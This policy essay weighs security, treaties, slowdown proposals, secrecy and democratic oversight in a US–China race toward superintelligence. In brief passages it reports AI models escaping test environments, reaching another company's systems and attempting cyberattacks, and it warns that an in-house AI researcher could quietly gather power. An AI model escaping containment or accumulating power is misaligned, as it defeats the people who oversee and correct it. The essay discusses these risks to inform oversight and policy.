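China could try to keep up by stealing American AI. A stolen copy of an automated AI researcher could halve the gap opened by an intelligence explosion, at least while the United States had no more than twice as many chips as China. A lock-down that stopped theft would protect the American lead, but it would also remove one of China's reasons to wait.

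Strong security would also block the mild forms of sabotage. SL5, RAND's highest security level, is meant to keep out a hostile state's hackers and agents, but not to withstand its missiles. An alarmed government that could no longer slow the project quietly would have to either do nothing or do something much more violent. For this reason, Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM over an American race might decide not to pursue SL5. People who prefer the race should want hardened data centres and a credible threat to retaliate.

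Hendrycks and his co-authors want labs to keep model weights from terrorists, but they also rely on rival states being able to spy on the labs. These aims are compatible only if a lab's security can stop criminals but not governments. That level of security is roughly SL3, where one outside estimate puts the leading American labs, but AI is making criminals harder to stop at that level.

Secrecy can also prevent a state from reassuring its rivals. If an American lab stopped training its most dangerous model, Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe an announcement about it, and they could learn nothing by watching a windowless building with no outside connections. They might plan for the worst. But openness would reassure them only if the facts were reassuring. Showing Beijing that American AI was years ahead and still accelerating would make an attack more likely.

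A worried rival mostly wants to know how much computing power a project is using and whether it is training a stronger model. In principle, a lab could prove these facts without revealing the weights and training methods that a thief would want. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors could examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the operator was keeping to the agreed limits, though they call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had given the inspectors secret loyalties, which auditors can't yet reliably rule out.

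### Are treaties too unstable?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner dismisses hopes for an early safety treaty. He argues that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement and race ahead, and would fear that the other was about to do the same. He would rather the United States win a clear lead first and then offer China a deal from a position of strength.

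This argument is stronger the faster AI is improving when somebody cheats. If inspectors take three months to discover a secret project, the cheat gains three months of progress at today's speed, or 30 months' worth if research is running ten times faster. Nuclear arms control faced less of this problem, because a few hidden warheads made little difference between countries that had thousands. So Aschenbrenner is probably right about a treaty signed in the middle of an intelligence explosion. His argument is much weaker against an earlier agreement, especially one that stopped the explosion from starting.

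Inspectors could partly check compliance with such an agreement from outside. They could estimate a large data centre's capacity from satellite images, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's. Finding out how the chips are being used is much harder, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. By mid-September 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a call for tools to pace automated AI research. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, consider such tools essential but say that the science of verification is only beginning and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

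Better algorithms would make the inspectors' job harder each year. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner roughly estimates they did up to 2024, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. A treaty that limited only large data centres would slowly stop working, so the treaty would also have to restrict research or allow inspectors into much smaller buildings.

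Hendrycks and his co-authors agree with Aschenbrenner that a treaty without verification would be worthless. They disagree with him about how to deal with cheating, because they expect rivals to sabotage a secret project once they discover it. That threat could also persuade a state to accept inspectors, who might convince its rivals that sabotage was unnecessary. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

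### The proposals to slow down

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress, after unreleased models escaped from test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps. Companies would admit independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the evaluators the key to verification and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has since begun to admit them. The evaluators could show an American regulator that a lab was keeping its commitments, but Beijing would have little reason to trust a team chosen by an American company.

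On 30 November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models even if a company meant to use them only internally. A much more capable new model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait in the meantime. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

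Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If China carried on at full speed, a five-month delay would use up most of a seven-month lead.

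In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China is long enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. That is true for a delay of a few months, but Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which no American lead could cover, so China would have to slow down too.

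OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each limit. They also acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, and a lower score is better. The measure is simple, but it can miss abilities that a model gains later by trial and error, and no one can measure a model that a lab has concealed. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify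 where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Aschenbrenner expects any agreement to fail on those questions.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September appeals as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to Beijing's fierce opposition to any attempt to contain its economy, and think the government could change its mind if Chinese models began to show the same dangers. American policy gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports coordination with China but also wants to keep the chip controls, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese leaders could interpret that as a request to accept second place.

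In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently behind. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. This threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to dominate them, which would make sabotage attractive.

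When President Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). These agreements don't limit either country's AI, but they could prevent a war if they let one government ask the other whether a failure in a data centre was an accident.

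Lifland would go much further and pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time for talks with Beijing and show that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American labs would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing. With an American lead of about seven months, negotiators would have to work faster than they did on the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which took two and a half years to negotiate.

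## Does secrecy protect a democracy or help someone capture it?

A lock-down lets fewer people see a lab's best AI. This makes spying harder, but it also means fewer people know what the AI can do, what its owners use it for and whom it obeys. If a chief executive or a president turned the AI against the country, it would be up to those people to raise the alarm.

The two effects are closely linked. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in 100 people with access is a spy and each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting a serious abuse.

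| People with access | Chance that at least one is a spy | Chance that at least one reports an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | over 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |

Plotters who chose those ten people for their loyalty would face even less risk of exposure.

However, spies want the model weights and training methods, while voters, judges and legislators need to know whose orders the AI follows, who may use it and roughly what it can do. Those facts would do little to help anyone build a copy.

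### Fewer witnesses

Leo Szilard, who persuaded Fermi to keep the graphite measurements secret in 1940, later found that secrecy could also silence him. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan until the United States had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan the chance to accept them. The army classified the petition, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The scientists could not turn to newspapers or Congress, because the project was secret.

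Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for sharing a safety document with outside experts. An employee who did the same in the kind of government project he recommends might go to prison.

Outsiders sometimes learn of a failure only because it affects them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity* how OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test in July 2026 and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. They blame the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. An air-gapped lab might have contained the models, but the public might then never have heard about the mistake.

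*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that an AI system doing research inside a company could also gather power for its own ends. Without good monitoring, people might not notice until the danger was growing too fast to stop. Strict security can help, because a lab that records every command and file transfer has far better evidence than one that doesn't. But if the lab's leaders are the suspects, someone else has to be able to read the records.

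### Slower safety research

Secrecy would hamper safety researchers outside the labs as well as those in secure enclaves. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety and would limit public debate about the risks.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumes the government would use a secure lead for safety work. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe. The voluntary White House accord's call for outside evaluators is some evidence against this.

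The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began largely out of fear of a German bomb, but it did not slow down after Allied intelligence had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason.

Nobody has measured how much secrecy would slow AI safety research. The closest evidence comes from biology, where the American government began investigating researchers' ties to China in 2018.

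### Suspicion of foreign-born researchers

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat Chinese economic espionage. Two years later a senior official told prosecutors in all 94 federal districts to bring such cases. John C. Yang, who runs the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, testified to the House Select Committee on China in June 2026 that there was no apparent reason to think every district had any (Yang 2026, *Testimony of John C. Yang*). He accepted that Chinese espionage is a serious threat, but argued that the initiative had been a poor way of finding it.

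*MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned paperwork, such as failing to mention Chinese ties on a grant application. Almost 90 per cent of the defendants in the department's press releases were of Asian descent.

That percentage is weak evidence of bias by itself, because a search for China's agents might find many people with Chinese backgrounds. The results in court are better evidence. Yang cites research on Economic Espionage Act cases, which found that defendants of Asian descent were acquitted, had their charges dropped, or received only probation for a false statement twice as often as other defendants. This suggests that prosecutors had charged them on weaker evidence.

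A criminal charge can do great damage even if it fails. Prosecutors had Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, arrested in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had broken up.

A survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The sample was not random, and the researchers warn that it probably exaggerates the China Initiative's effect. Publication records also show more scientists leaving, though the evidence is less dramatic. By 2018, depending on field and seniority, Chinese-origin scientists were already returning to China at three to five times the rate of 2005 to 2010, and by 2021 at five to six times that rate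 in most fields. The total was still small, but it included Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who went on to head an AI institute at Peking University.

Researchers who stayed also became less productive. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,000 who had worked only with other foreigners. After the government's main funder of medical research began its investigations in 2018, the first group published about 2 per cent fewer papers than expected, and citations of its work fell by about 10 per cent. The pandemic may explain part of this, but the decline began in 2019. AI labs might suffer more, because a researcher who fails a lab's vetting cannot work there at all, whereas these life scientists could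 still do their jobs.

Even careful vetting would flag mostly innocent people. If ten of a lab's 1,000 researchers were spies, investigators who detected 80 per cent of spies but wrongly suspected 5 per cent of everyone else would flag eight spies and about 50 innocent people. They would miss the other two spies. If the lab dismissed everyone they flagged, about six in seven of the people it dismissed would be innocent.

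The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said it was "not the right approach" (Michigan Public, 2022). Senator Grassley (2022) objected, citing the threat from Beijing. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2025), the department then shifted from prosecuting individual researchers to bringing civil claims against their universities. Samson (2026) reported in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* that a House committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 to tell the department to revive the initiative's policies, but that lawmakers dropped the plan the following January.

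At the hearing where Yang testified, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, attributed much of China's economic rise to a "highly strategic" state campaign of theft (Shedd, 2026). Both men could be right, since a country can face a large spying campaign and still investigate the wrong people. Yang wants investigators to start from specific evidence of what a person has done, and agencies to report how many cases they open, drop and win. Labs can follow the same principle with limits on outgoing data and two-person approval, which apply to everyone and also work against spies with no connection to China.

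### Power in fewer hands

Aschenbrenner trusts American checks and balances, which he says "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

Checks and balances depend on information. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful military spending, asked about a mysterious plant being built in Washington state. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The plant would make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Truman learned the project's purpose only after he became president in April 1945. Most members of Congress had also voted to fund it without knowing its purpose.

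American democracy survived the secrecy around the atomic bomb, but a bomb is of little use for governing a country. Superintelligence could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has stopped past coups, so a secret AI project would be far more dangerous if the people controlling it wanted to seize power.

### Does calling it a race make it one?

In July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Deogin argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the essays could help create the contest they describe. The argument relies on securitisation, a theory from international relations. Securitising an issue means persuading people that it threatens their survival, so that they accept measures they would normally reject.

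Deogin illustrates the theory with a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb it. But if a missile killed five people, many would think it reasonable to bomb the launch site. What counts as a security threat therefore depends partly on how people think about it, not just on the number of deaths.

The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers have dealt with dangers to all humanity, including nuclear and biological weapons. He found that they tended to fail when each treated the danger as a matter of national survival, because they then competed instead of restraining one another. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". If leaders adopt this national-security view, Deogin expects them to race even without a serious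 competitor, hide the work inside the security services and push cautious scientists aside.

Others agree that Americans have exaggerated the race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is rushing towards superintelligence, but fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race as mostly between American companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that officials and companies use the rivalry with China to resist safety rules at home, and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

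Stephen Clare replies in a comment that Deogin's essay treats the problem as a choice between stories and overlooks incentives. If superintelligence could make one country dominant, governments would have reason to race for it no matter how people described it. Spies didn't need *Situational Awareness* to motivate them either, since Linwei Ding began copying Google's files two years before it appeared.

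Sears's historical cases also leave cause and effect uncertain. Governments cooperated to protect the ozone layer, but industry could replace the harmful chemicals, and ozone depletion offered no military advantage. Perhaps states use the language of national survival when they already have strong reasons to compete. Deogin counts biological weapons as a partial success for cooperation, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme.

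Still, a government's incentives depend on what it believes, and influential essays can change those beliefs. Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The critique is therefore more convincing against a secret national project than against ordinary security. Deogin accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights may be useful, but thinks governments can introduce them through normal politics. In a later reply to readers, Deogin is less sure even about cybersecurity, because a country that expects rivals to steal its AI has less to gain from racing.

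### Open-weight models as a check on power

Letting everyone download AI models is one way to stop a few people from monopolising the technology. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could then run capable models that no company or president could switch off. Foreign governments have similar reasons to want such models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They recommend open-weight models as one safeguard.

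*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting such models without other safeguards would drive people to badly governed copies and less transparent services and leave poorer countries more dependent on a few suppliers.

The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can also remove the safeguards of open-weight models more easily than those of closed ones. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the group because it was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier would have been monitoring its use.

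Open-weight models are becoming good enough for such attacks. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not block the attempts.

How much open weights help hostile states depends on who releases them. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weaker ones would keep almost nothing from China. But if an American lab published its best model, China would gain about seven months of progress, and North Korea far more.

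Open-weight models would also be a weak defence against a coup during an intelligence explosion. They lag the leading models by some months, which could then amount to years of progress at today's pace. An opposition party would have few chips to run its model on, while the government or a leading lab might run millions of copies. Open models are a better check while AI improves slowly, when they could help outsiders spot propaganda, find software flaws or challenge a government's legal arguments.

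*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a compromise in which developers could publish models up to a certain level of ability, while the most advanced would remain protected as national-security assets. This would keep many of the benefits of openness, but it would do nothing to check the people who control the protected models, who are best placed to seize power.

### Overseeing a secret project

A lab could keep its weights secret and publish the rules its AI follows, including whose orders take priority and what it must refuse to do. American surveillance law shows how this can fail. A public law passed in 1978 set up a secret court to approve spying on foreign agents. In 2006 the court began approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, based on a secret interpretation of a later law. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents, and two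 years later an appeals court ruled that the later law had never allowed the programme. Publishing an AI's rules would therefore not be enough. Officials would also have to publish how they interpret the rules, and someone independent would have to test whether the AI obeys them.

Outside experts with security clearances could do the testing, as they have done successfully for nuclear weapons. In 1990 three physicists examined the safety of American warheads for a congressional committee. They found that some lacked modern protection against accidents and published their main conclusions without revealing how to build a bomb. AI evaluators have less independence when the company decides what they may publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report on Anthropic's research speed. Evaluators who answered to Congress could at least give legislators the full report.

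Legislators can also find problems themselves. The 1946 law that put America's atomic programme under civilian control also created a joint committee of Congress with a right to be kept "fully and currently informed". In 1960 its members toured bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, guarded by very few Americans. Their warnings helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for such weapons in 1962. But the committee came to promote the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

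Legislators can make only limited use of secrets they cannot reveal. At a public Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not do so knowingly. Wyden knew the answer was false but could not lawfully say why. An oversight committee for AI would need a way to make its findings public when the executive objects.

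Whistleblowing has a mixed record too. Since 1998, American intelligence staff have been able to take urgent complaints to Congress through an inspector general. In 2019 an official used this route to report President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The acting intelligence director initially withheld the complaint, but it reached Congress and led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump later dismissed the inspector general who had handled it. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns internally before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with crimes carrying up to 35 years in prison, then dropped all the serious charges in 2011. A protected channel at an AI lab would have to cover employees and contractors, and deliver complaints to someone whom neither the chief executive nor the president could dismiss alone.

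Dividing access to the AI itself among several institutions would be a stronger check, but there is less experience with it. After 1946 a civilian commission held America's atomic bombs. The military demanded weapons it could use at short notice, so presidents gradually handed the bombs over, and within about 15 years the armed forces held most of them. An AI project would face similar pressure whenever its leaders said a rival was catching up.

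*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board that would limit the authority of AI systems, with closer oversight as those systems sped up research. Such a board could restrain a president only if the president could not replace its members at will. Courts and legislatures would also need their own experts and enough computing power to check what the project told them.

These arrangements are easier to set up before an agency becomes powerful. Congress created a committee to watch the atomic programme from the start, but the Senate did not set up a permanent intelligence committee until 1976, 29 years after the CIA was founded. By then investigators had discovered that the agency had secretly opened Americans' mail for about 20 years.
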